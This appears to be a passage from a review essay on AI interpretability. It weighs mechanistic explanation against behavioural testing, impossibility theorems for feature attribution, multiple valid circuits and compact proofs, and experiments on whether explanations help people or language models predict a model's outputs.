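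Steel's method looks promising here because a network has exactly the same weights whatever input it receives, whereas rats and people have different livers. Researchers can also record every part of the network. But to see what a part does on a new input, they normally have to run the network on that input, which already produces the output they wanted to predict. This is an extreme form of Steel's circle. To avoid it, researchers could check a few inputs of a new kind and predict the rest, or run only the early layers and predict what the later ones will do. They could also study the weights directly, without any input.

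Partial knowledge of a mechanism can be worse than none. Someone who knew how the liver activates aflatoxin, but not how it neutralizes the product, would expect mice to get cancer as easily as rats do, and would be more confident of this than someone who knew nothing about livers. Kästner and Crook say that researchers can gain something useful without explaining a model all the way down to its individual weights. This is right, but omitting the details inside a part is different from omitting a whole part, such as the neutralizing step in the liver.

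The original Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse included channels that open and close in the cell membrane, but it did not describe the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver therefore considers it only a sketch of a mechanism, while other philosophers think that leaving out such detail can improve an explanation. The omission does not make the model's predictions worse as long as the channels behave as the model assumes. If the model had left out one kind of channel, its predictions would have been wrong whenever that channel mattered. A researcher with an incomplete circuit often cannot tell whether it is missing a whole component or only details of how a component works.

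The third premise, that more explanations of single outputs won't help, is the easiest to challenge. The loan applicant had two counterfactual explanations, one about her income and one about her debt. Suppose she assumes that the income needed for approval rises in a straight line with debt. Her explanations give two points on that line: an income of 50 at a debt of 20, and an income of 45 at a debt of 10. The required income therefore rises by 5 for every 10 of debt, so that

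$$\text{income needed} = 40 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\text{debt}$$

This is the bank's rule, so she can tell her friend, who owes 40, that he will need an income of 60. She worked this out without looking inside the bank's model.

Her assumption happened to be true, but neither explanation could have shown that it was. If the bank also refused everyone with a debt above 100, her formula would wrongly predict a loan for someone with a debt of 120 and an income of 110. More contrasts would help only if one of them involved a large debt, and mathematical proofs show that explanations can leave a model's other behavior undetermined. Someone who had read the bank's program would have seen the extra condition. A well-chosen set of contrasts can predict as well as knowledge of the mechanism within the range it covers, as the gardener's equation can, but choosing the set well may require some idea of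 how the model works.

Kästner and Crook concede that mechanistic interpretability won't predict all the effects of using a model in a particular social setting, and claim only that it gives deeper and more general insight than the alternative. They also expect it to require far more resources, so it may be worth doing only where the stakes are high. They hope to partly offset this by transferring findings from one language model to another, because they think systems that do the same complex task efficiently tend to develop similar organization. This would be an extrapolation between different systems, like the one from rats to people, and would need the same kind of checking.

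### Starting from behavior

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers should start with what a model does in a wide range of realistic situations. They mainly criticize attempts to find out whether language models have beliefs, desires or intentions by looking for internal states that play the right role. This is a narrower target than mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

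Researchers often look for beliefs in a model by training a probe, a small classifier that detects some property from the model's internal activity, such as whether a statement is true or false. Friedman and Duede recount that an early probe of this kind, trained on affirmative statements, failed on statements containing negations. Later probes did better, but even a probe that works on both kinds of statement can't show that the model believes what it treats as true. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer may accept a client's story in court. We tell belief from acceptance by varying the evidence and the stakes and seeing what the person does.

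In their wider argument, they draw on a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues. One of its examples is that nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. A more telling example is fish that navigate with weak electric fields. When two of them meet, each changes its signal so that they don't interfere. Researchers mapped this response in detail by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They didn't realize that prey produce signals over a much narrower area until they observed how the fish catch prey. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism. Their earlier results were correct, but they came from one kind of input and gave no sign of this mechanism.

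Friedman and Duede suggest varying a language model's training or standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools the model can use, and how much earlier conversation it is given. On the last of these, they cite a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked language models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as disposable or reusable utensils. The models then debated the issue, faced attempts to persuade them, or read about it. When the researchers asked again, both the stated views and the choices had shifted.

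This result is a useful warning to anyone who tests a model only at the start of a conversation, and researchers got the result without looking inside the models. It also shows a limit of relying on behavior, because the models' first answers were a poor guide to their later ones. Friedman and Duede accept that behavior in one context may not carry over to another, and they regard slow progress, one context at a time, as appropriate caution. But Kästner and Crook's first premise was that nobody can try every context. Observed behavior supports a forecast about an untried context only if there is some reason to think that context resembles the old ones in the ways that matter.

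Friedman and Duede don't reject work on mechanisms. Like Kästner and Crook, they judge evidence by whether it comes from what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, one that a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. Repeating a sum that already appears in the prompt is not a severe test of whether a language model can add, because the two copying heads would also pass it.

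## Mathematical results on what explanations can establish

Sometimes one can prove that no test of a certain kind will tell two hypotheses apart. Suppose one neural network accepts a string of brackets whenever it has as many closing brackets as opening ones, while another accepts it only if the brackets are also properly nested. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, define both rules by counting. Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* symbols of a string with *n* symbols. The string satisfies the counting rule if

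$$o(n) = c(n)$$

and it satisfies the nesting rule if, in addition,

$$o(j) \ge c(j) \quad \text{for every } j \text{ from 1 to } n$$

The extra condition is that every closing bracket must close an earlier open one. Training uses only strings that satisfy both rules or neither, so a network can score perfectly in training by following either rule.

| String | Opening minus closing brackets, after each symbol | Counting network | Nesting network |
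|---|---|---|---|
| `(()` | 1, 2, 1 | rejects | rejects |
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accepts | accepts |
| `)(()` | −1, 0, 1, 0 | accepts | rejects |

Both networks reject "(()" and accept "(())". Each rejected "(()" rather than accepting it because the string lacked a final ")", so the same contrastive explanation is correct for both. The networks agree on every string like those used in training, so any contrast between two such strings holds for both networks or for neither, and no number of these contrasts can show which rule a network follows. But only the counting network accepts ")(()", where the extra ")" is at the front.

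That one contrast separates these two networks, but a network that rejects ")(()" doesn't necessarily follow the nesting rule. A third network might handle all training-like strings correctly and accept any other string that begins with "(". A few of the networks that Li and colleagues trained did this. Such a network would also reject ")(()", but it would accept "())(", which is not properly nested. How much a contrast establishes depends on which other rules the network might follow.

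### When feature attribution is no better than guessing

Feature attribution gives each entry of an input a number for its contribution to one output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that two of the most popular methods, SHAP (which uses Shapley values) and Integrated Gradients, can fail completely to predict what a model would do if an entry changed. Both methods are complete and linear, and compare the input with a baseline, such as an average or blank input.

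In the loan example, the applicant has an income of 45 and a debt of 20 (in thousands of dollars), and the bank's formula, income minus half of debt, gives her a score of 35. The baseline is someone who earns 40 and owes 30, and whose score is 25. A complete method must divide the difference of 10 between income and debt with nothing left over. A linear method treats each term of a sum separately, so income gets 45 − 40 = 5 and debt gets −½ × (20 − 30) = 5.

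These numbers are a good guide to the bank's formula because its score changes at a constant rate with each entry. Suppose a neural network scores people on income alone, giving 25 at an income of 40 and 35 at an income of 45. Completeness fixes the attribution for income at 10, whatever the network does at other incomes. The score might rise steadily, by 2 for every extra 1 of income, or it might climb to 37 at an income of 44 and then fall, passing through 35 at an income of 45. A small raise would help the applicant in the first case and hurt her in the second, but the attribution is the same.

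The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, the entry can take a continuous range of values around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the set of models that might be in use is rich enough to combine the behavior in question near the input with piecewise linear behavior everywhere else. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition.

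"No better than guessing" refers here to a user's worst-case accuracy. The user must decide, from the attribution alone, whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant's own. The user has some chance of being right about the rising model that is hardest to recognize, and some chance of being right about the hardest falling model. Flipping a coin makes both chances ½, and always answering "rises" makes them 1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that with a complete and linear method the two chances never add up to more than 1. Guessing without the attributions already reaches that total, so no way of reading them can guarantee better results.

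This result covers the worst case, and training might rarely produce the models for which attribution fails. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found a family of very simple curves for which the attribution has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested the attributions on tasks such as predicting whether raising or lowering an entry would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case.

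The theorem does not cover every case. SHAP and Integrated Gradients work if the model is linear, as they did for the bank's formula. The gradient, which is the slope of the output at the input, correctly shows the effect of a small enough change. In the experiments, the gradient and similar local methods sometimes did much better than guessing when the data came from tables, but not when it consisted of images.

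The user can also collect many contrasts by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. This works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, because any real effect must then cover a range of inputs that random trials will eventually hit. In an example with ten entries, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a given level of sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of entries. Even when the limit is known, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still do no better than guessing.

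Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, proved a related result that covers counterfactual explanations. They take all the functions the model might be, keep those that give the output the user received, and then keep only those that would have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step makes the set of functions less complex, where complexity means roughly how well functions in the set can fit random data. An explanation can rule out some functions without being informative in this sense. For example, "You would have been approved if you had earned 50" rules out every function that refuses the same form with earnings of 50, but the remaining functions can still do almost anything with other forms.

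Günther and colleagues proved that counterfactual explanations are uninformative in this sense if the model might be any differentiable function. They become informative if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the bank promises that an extra $1,000 of income never moves the score by more than 1 point, and tells the applicant that she would have scored 45 with an income of 55. Since approval requires a score of 40, she can be sure that any income from 50 to 60 would have been enough with her debt of 20. She needed a much stronger assumption to work out the bank's whole formula from two contrasts. Günther and colleagues also show that gradient explanations can be informative if the developer guarantees that they hold throughout a neighborhood of the input.

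### Many mechanisms that fit one network

Looking inside a network provides far more evidence than observing only its inputs and outputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this evidence is enough to identify a single mechanism. They trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations.

One task was XOR, in which the network has to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can build this from simpler operations in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check separately for "1 then 0" and "0 then 1", and output 1 if it finds either.

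Méloux and colleagues searched a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each for explanations of how it computes XOR. They first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and then for consistent ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, which makes 45,543 explanations. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons whose activity could stand for the algorithm's intermediate results. A match counted only if changing the neurons' activity affected the network's output exactly as changing the intermediate result would affect the algorithm's. They found another 159 perfect matches this way, including some for each algorithm.

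Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Listing every explanation is impossible in a network of realistic size, but in a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

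These totals need some care, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they locate the same algorithm in different neurons. But there can be real disagreement about which parts matter, as a made-up example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) shows. A network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and combines six components by XOR:

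| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | *x*₂ | *x*₁ | *x*₁ | *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ | *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ | 0 |

Equal values cancel under XOR, so the network's output is always *x*₂. Component 1 is a perfect circuit by itself. Components 2 and 4 together are another, since *x*₁ XOR (*x*₁ XOR *x*₂) is *x*₂, and neither produces *x*₂ alone. The two circuits share no components. Preferring component 1 because it is smaller would not make it a complete account of the network.

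Both circuits predict the output correctly for every possible input, but they are worse at predicting what happens if an engineer changes the network. Someone who thinks the mechanism consists of components 2 and 4 would expect removing component 1 to make no difference, but the output would then always be 0. Someone who thinks the mechanism is component 1 would expect removing component 2 to make no difference, but the output would then change to *x*₁ XOR *x*₂.

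Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a unique explanation may not be necessary. If people want explanations to predict and control a system, any explanation that lets them do so is enough. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Something similar may be true of larger networks. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models and found that circuits with different structures were largely interchangeable.

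This reply works only if the explanations also give the same predictions for untested inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts that explanations are tools for prediction and control, but objects that explanations which fit the known data equally well can diverge on new data, as the counting and nesting rules do.

The same paper distinguishes two reasons why several explanations might fit. In underspecification, the evidence is insufficient to decide between them, as with bracket strings from the training distribution. In overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behavior, much as either of a person's two kidneys can filter blood. The paper suggests addressing underspecification by restricting which explanations are admissible, for example by requiring them to be simple. Overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions,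 such as disabling one kidney and then testing the other.

### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

A researcher could prove how well a network performs on all its possible inputs by running it on every one and counting the correct answers. This requires no understanding of the network, but there are usually far too many inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that knowing the mechanism can make the proof much shorter.

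Researchers trained 151 small networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each network's single attention head gave a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower whole number and copied the numbers in proportion to their weights. The largest number therefore usually dominated the output, and the order of the numbers hardly mattered.

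A proof in their sense has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation, applied to the weights of any network with this design, never gives a figure above the network's true accuracy. The second is the record of that calculation for a particular network. The calculation uses the worst case for anything the researchers leave out of their simplified account of the mechanism, so a mistaken account can make the guarantee uselessly low but not false.

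Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of doing this. Three of them show how the length of the proof and the strength of the guarantee are related:

| Proof | Knowledge of the mechanism | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The output comes from a weighted mixture, and order hardly matters | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
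| Sub-cubic | In addition, a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic proof reduces each input to simpler ones. Because the head produces a mixture, the proof only has to check inputs made of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For example, the network must answer 40 for the input 5, 40, 12, 20 if it answers 40 whenever the input consists of 40s, 5s and a final 20, and also whenever it consists of 40s, 12s and a final 20. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. The sub-cubic proof saves more work by putting all the numbers well below the largest into one group and checking only the least favorable case.

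A guarantee of this kind covers inputs that nobody has run, without assuming anything about how the network behaves on them. It doesn't identify the inputs that the network gets wrong, and it doesn't extend to lists of five numbers. Its usefulness also depends on how high the guaranteed accuracy is. There are about a trillion bracket strings of length 40, and roughly 12% of them have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't properly nested. The counting rule gets these wrong and is right on the other 88% or so. A proof that a network classifies at least 90% of all the strings correctly would therefore rule out the counting rule, but a proof for at least 70% would not.

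Compact proofs can also help decide between rival mechanisms. Two groups of researchers had given different explanations of networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both groups had missed. For rearrangements of five objects, their explanation led to a proof that ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. They could get no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

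In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which the networks of Gross and colleagues lacked. An MLP layer transforms the numbers at each position without moving information between positions. The network they studied added numbers modulo 59, as on a clock face with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had described its MLP layer's inputs and outputs but treated the layer itself as a black box. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron. This let them bound the layer's error without running it on all 59² = 3,481 inputs.

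### Why the proofs do not yet scale

All of these networks are tiny, and researchers had to write the proofs for each kind of network by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the work using a crosscoder, a separately trained network that describes the activity in many layers at once as a combination of features. The proof goes through the model layer by layer and keeps track of how far this description might be from the model's real activity. If *ε* is the largest possible error after a layer, then

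$$\varepsilon_{\text{after}} \le K\,\varepsilon_{\text{before}} + e$$

where *K* is the most by which the layer can magnify an error it receives and *e* is the new error that the description introduces there.

Even small errors can make the bound on a model's total error grow quickly with depth. If each layer can double the incoming error and add 0.01 of its own, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two, 0.07 after three and almost 41 after twelve. In practice many of the errors would probably cancel, but a proof can rely on this only if somebody understands why they do. Gross and colleagues had the same problem within a single attention head. When they assumed that small errors in its parts combined in the worst possible way, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The method in *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives useful bounds within single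 MLP layers of a small story-writing model, but not for the whole model.

Hadad and colleagues pursue a more modest aim, proving that a circuit's output stays close to the full image model's for every input in a continuous region around a given image. They use software that can prove statements about such regions. By contrast, circuits tested only on sample images can stop matching the model after tiny changes to the image.

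Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply similar software to language models, including GPT-2. They study separately trained networks that stand in for parts of a model, which researchers use because the stand-ins' features are easier to interpret. For a given sentence, they calculate how much a stand-in could differ from the part it replaces, over a region that contains every version of the sentence with synonyms substituted. The gap was substantial in every layer of GPT-2 and grew in later layers. The software cannot yet handle a whole language model, so they examined each layer separately.

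Retraining one stand-in with this test in mind reduced the guaranteed error by about 90%. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features for the original sentence would remain among the strongest whichever synonyms were chosen. The stand-in may not be the only cause, because GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

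## Experiments with people who are given explanations

The loan applicant worked out the bank's rule from two explanations only because she assumed that the income she needed rose linearly with her debt. People routinely make such assumptions and are often right. Mathematical proofs alone therefore can't establish how much an explanation helps someone predict, because that depends partly on psychology.

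### How people extend an explanation to new cases

To judge whether something true of one group is also true of another, people can ask why it is true of the first. In one example from a 1994 study, Steven Sloman told people that many secretaries have trouble financing a house, and asked how likely it was that many furniture movers do too. People judged such claims more probable when the same explanation fitted both groups, as moderate income does in this example. The explanations differ for bad backs, which secretaries get from sitting and furniture movers get from lifting.

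Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, asked whether the type of explanation matters when everyone has the same facts. They compared mechanistic explanations, which cite parts or processes, with functional explanations, which cite what a feature is for. In their first experiment, 252 American adults each read about one invented organism or artifact, such as a speckled plant called a narp. They explained in a sentence why narps have speckles, and then read about two more plants:

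| Plant | What causes the speckles | What the speckles do |
|---|---|---|
| Narp | XP2 gene | Attract butterflies, which help with pollination |
| Toma | XP2 gene | Provide camouflage |
| Lak | YZL gene | Attract butterflies, which help with pollination |

Finally, they learned, for example, that the narp's speckles were very dense, and rated from 1 to 9 how likely the other plants were to have dense speckles too.

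People who had given a functional explanation rated items with the same function about 0.9 points higher than people who hadn't. Giving a mechanistic explanation raised the ratings of items with the same cause by only about 0.3 points, a difference that could have been due to chance.

People might have picked their explanation to suit how they already expected to generalize, so Lombrozo and Gwynne supplied the explanation in a second experiment, with 484 adults. Everyone read about both the gene and the butterflies, but some then read that narps have speckles because of the gene, and others read that narps have speckles to attract butterflies. The average rating of items with the same function was 5.69 after the mechanistic explanation and 6.07 after the functional one, a small effect (a correlation of 0.14). Ratings of items with the same cause were almost equal, at 5.67 after the mechanistic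 explanation and 5.57 after the functional one.

Lombrozo and Gwynne hadn't expected this difference. They suggest that people may have understood the butterflies better than the fictional genes. Calling the gene an explanation may also have added nothing once people knew that it caused the speckles. By contrast, a feature can have effects that don't explain why it exists, such as a nose holding up glasses.

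The results are weak evidence against mechanistic explanations of the kind that neuroscientists and interpretability researchers give. "Because of the XP2 gene" names a cause but leaves out every step between the gene and the speckles, so it gives the reader almost nothing to reason with. The plant is also invented, so there is no right answer about its speckles. The experiments therefore show how people generalize, but not whether people who rely on functions make better predictions than people who rely on causes.

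### What a contrast leads people to notice

Other experiments have varied the comparison people make. Chin-Parker and Cantelon (2017), in *Contrastive Constraints Guide Explanation-Based Category Learning*, had people either describe items from two categories or explain why each item belonged to its category. What the explainers learned depended on how the two categories differed, as expected if they treated the other category as the foil.

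That is useful if the features that distinguish the two categories are the ones that matter later. In *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020) studied cases where other features matter too. Someone who explains why Alex rather than somebody else ate the cake will look for differences between people and pay less attention to differences between foods. In their study of 340 adults, participants needed to find more than one pattern to predict an outcome as accurately as possible. Committing to one contrast made them less likely to discover the other patterns.

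The loan applicant could easily make the same mistake. Comparing herself with the neighbor who has the same income would give her no reason to think about income, even though a dollar of income counts twice as much as a dollar of debt.

The three experiments in *The role of explanation in discovery and generalization* (2010) support the idea that explaining things, even to oneself, helps people find broad generalizations. But in two further experiments, reported in *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found that explaining hindered learning when the patterns had exceptions. Someone trying to explain the bank's decisions might therefore find the formula but overlook a rule that anyone with a debt above 100 is refused.

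*Effects of Feature Highlighting and Causal Explanations on Category Learning* (2022) comes somewhat closer to comparing contrasts with deeper explanations. In its experiments, people learned to classify rocks. Pointing out the features that distinguish one type from another clearly helped them classify new rocks, provided that the types were easy to confuse and the features were reliable. Explaining what causes those features did not help any further. This makes sense if the new rocks have the same distinguishing features as the old ones, since people can then use the features without knowing what causes them. An explanation of the causes might be more useful for a rock that lacks the usual features.

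### Overestimating how well one understands a mechanism

People are poor judges of how well they understand mechanisms. The best-known evidence comes from Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

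People reported understanding the mechanism less after trying to explain it. Johnson and colleagues later calculated from two of Rozenblit and Keil's studies that the drop was about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.49). People overestimated their understanding less when the subject was facts, movie plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. In a later study by Matthew Fisher and Keil, people with degrees still overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics.

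People may have this illusion partly because they confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices. Half the students saw each device whole, and the others saw it with its parts exposed, for instance a stapler in six pieces. Students rated their understanding at an average of 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for devices with visible parts. The difference appeared for every device except the spray bottle.

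The students were randomly assigned to the two groups, so those who saw the parts presumably knew as much about staplers as the others. The pictures probably reminded them of what they didn't know. If something similar happens with AI, asking users how well they understand a model would be a bad way to compare explanations, and testing what they can predict would be safer. Users could learn something from a diagram of a circuit and still rate their understanding lower, while "you would have been approved if you had earned 50" could leave them overconfident.

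### Predicting what an AI model will do

Researchers use two main tests of simulatability. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output after a change to that input. With the bank's model, a person in a forward test might predict whether it will approve a stranger's form. In a counterfactual test, they might predict whether it would have approved the applicant's own form if the debt had been 15.

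Two problems can distort tests of whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. If the model is usually right, people can predict most of its outputs by working out the right answers. If they see an explanation of the output they are trying to predict, the explanation may reveal it. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal addressed both problems in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). In their forward tests, people studied explanations for some inputs, then predicted the model's outputs for others without explanations. Hase and Bansal also balanced the model's correct and incorrect outputs, required a prediction for every input, and compared the results with those of people who had seen the same examples without explanations.

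One study tested five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data, and found clear benefits in only two cases. The feature-attribution method LIME helped with tabular data, and explanations that compared the input with a typical example helped in counterfactual tests. Another method showed people how an input would have to change to get a different output, much as a counterfactual explanation does, but there was no clear evidence that it helped. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them.

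Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How People Reason with Counterfactual and Causal Explanations for Artificial Intelligence Decisions*, studied the effect of stating a contrast more directly. A counterfactual explanation might be "if you had asked for a lower amount, your loan application would have been approved". The matching causal explanation would be that the bank refused the application because the amount was high. Across four experiments, 731 participants saw an AI system's inputs, decisions and explanations. The decisions were about either a familiar subject, drinking and driving, or an unfamiliar one, chemical safety.

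Participants found the counterfactual explanations more helpful, but they predicted the AI's decisions no better with them than with the causal ones. This isn't very surprising, because both explanations name the same factor. However, the counterfactual explanations improved participants' own decisions about the same cases more than the causal ones did.

Buçinca and colleagues (2025) also found a benefit from contrasts in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their system predicted what a person would probably choose and explained why the AI had chosen something else. In an experiment with 628 people, this improved participants' ability to decide without the AI, compared with explanations that only justified the AI's choice. The result fits Miller's view that people want explanations with a foil, and this foil was well chosen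 because it was probably the mistake the person was about to make.

Learning to do a task well is different from learning to predict a model. If the model is good at the task, people who do the task well can usually predict its answers too, but not when it makes mistakes, which is when prediction matters most.

### Explanations that language models give of their own answers

Language models can also explain their answers in words. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three properties such explanations can have. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the model's underlying computation, plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and useful if it helps them achieve some goal. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Like the wrong account of how machine M2 multiplies, an unfaithful explanation could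 also, in principle, help people predict what the model will do.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a model's explanations of its own answers help people predict how it will answer follow-up questions. They used 28 volunteers and GPT-4, a model from 2023. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question, the model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the model's answer to the follow-up, first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. Random guesses would be right half the time.

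| How the follow-up differs | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different quantity word | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% |
| Added facts | A question about whether an animal is a good pet now mentions that it is a wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced term | A cheetah races a sports car instead of a car | 76% | 80% |
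| Changed assumption | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| Whatever change a language model came up with | | 53% | 53% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700. Hong and Roth note that their study was too small to measure effects of this size reliably. The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is worrying because their predictions had hardly improved. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from considering the same question a second time.

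The volunteers' written reasons show that the explanations helped when they included a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one volunteer read that American schools give free or cheap lunches to students who qualify, and inferred how the model would answer a question about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. The explanations helped much less when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had assumed. Another volunteer read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and had no idea how the model would answer once a condition had changed.

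Some explanations were misleading. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a volunteer to expect the model to call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's answer to the follow-up question but can turn a volunteer's correct prediction into a wrong one.

### When a language model takes the person's place

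Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now give the explanations to another language model and ask it to make the predictions. Hong and Roth tested both people and language models. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker language model, about 15 for the stronger one, and 2 for the volunteers. The comparison is not exact, because the volunteers saw only GPT-4's explanations and a sample of the questions. The language models also had to decide whether they had enough information to predict an answer, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often.

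On the questions that the volunteers answered, the language model gave the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time. With two possible answers, this isn't much better than chance, so the model is a doubtful substitute for people.

A second paper, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compares different explanations using only language models as predictors. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The predictor, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to another about the same passage, in 1,204 such pairs. Hong and Roth call the second question counterfactual, but it was just a different question, so this was closer to a forward test. The gain is the rise in the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer:

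| Explanation | Gain in percentage points, across the three models |
|---|---|
| Reasoning that the model wrote before answering | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| A justification that the model wrote after answering | 3 to 4 |
| A fluent rewriting of the most influential evidence | 2 |
| The single most influential word or piece of a word | −1 to 1 |

The written reasoning seems to be far better than the rest, though about three-quarters of the benefit of Llama's reasoning had little to do with Llama in particular. With that reasoning, the predictor gained 24.0 points when predicting Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 points when predicting the other two models' answers.

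An example shows where it might come from. One question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The predictor supplied a date when it had no explanation, but correctly expected the model to give no answer once it saw the model's reasoning, which pointed out the mismatch. Anyone who understood the passage could have made that prediction, whichever model was answering. The remaining 6 points or so are a better estimate of what the reasoning conveyed about Llama itself, although some of those could also reflect similarities between the other two models.

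In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues studied models that classify texts, for example by deciding whether a movie review is positive or which profession a biography describes. A second language model, the simulator, tried to predict the classifier's outputs on new texts.

Half of the test texts were ones that the classifier got wrong. A simulator that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct class would therefore score 50%. Yet simulators scored above 70% on several datasets when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. To reach 70%, a simulator that got every text right where the classifier did would also have to match 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

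$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 70\%$$

Perhaps the same texts misled both models. In any case, the simulator had received no explanation and no example of the classifier's behavior.

Adding explanations made only a small difference. Three of the four simulators improved slightly, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, got worse. For one set of biographies, one method described the concept most relevant to dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "Scholarship" and "Professor" and treated the concept as evidence against the class. The average score was 71.2% with either method's explanations. Explicitly telling a simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

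Poché and colleagues think that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves and paid little attention to the explanations. They don't claim to have proved this. Explanations helped most clearly when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, as one would expect if simulators use explanations only when they can't easily solve the task.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" forces the simulator to learn from the explanations what each label means, but Poché and colleagues showed that it also creates another shortcut. They made up a worthless explanation that gave only the class's real name, for instance telling the simulator that a text was in Class 1 because of the concept "surgeon". This explanation beat every real method they tested. The simulator could use it to translate the labels back into professions and then classify the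 biographies itself, without learning anything about how the classifier worked.

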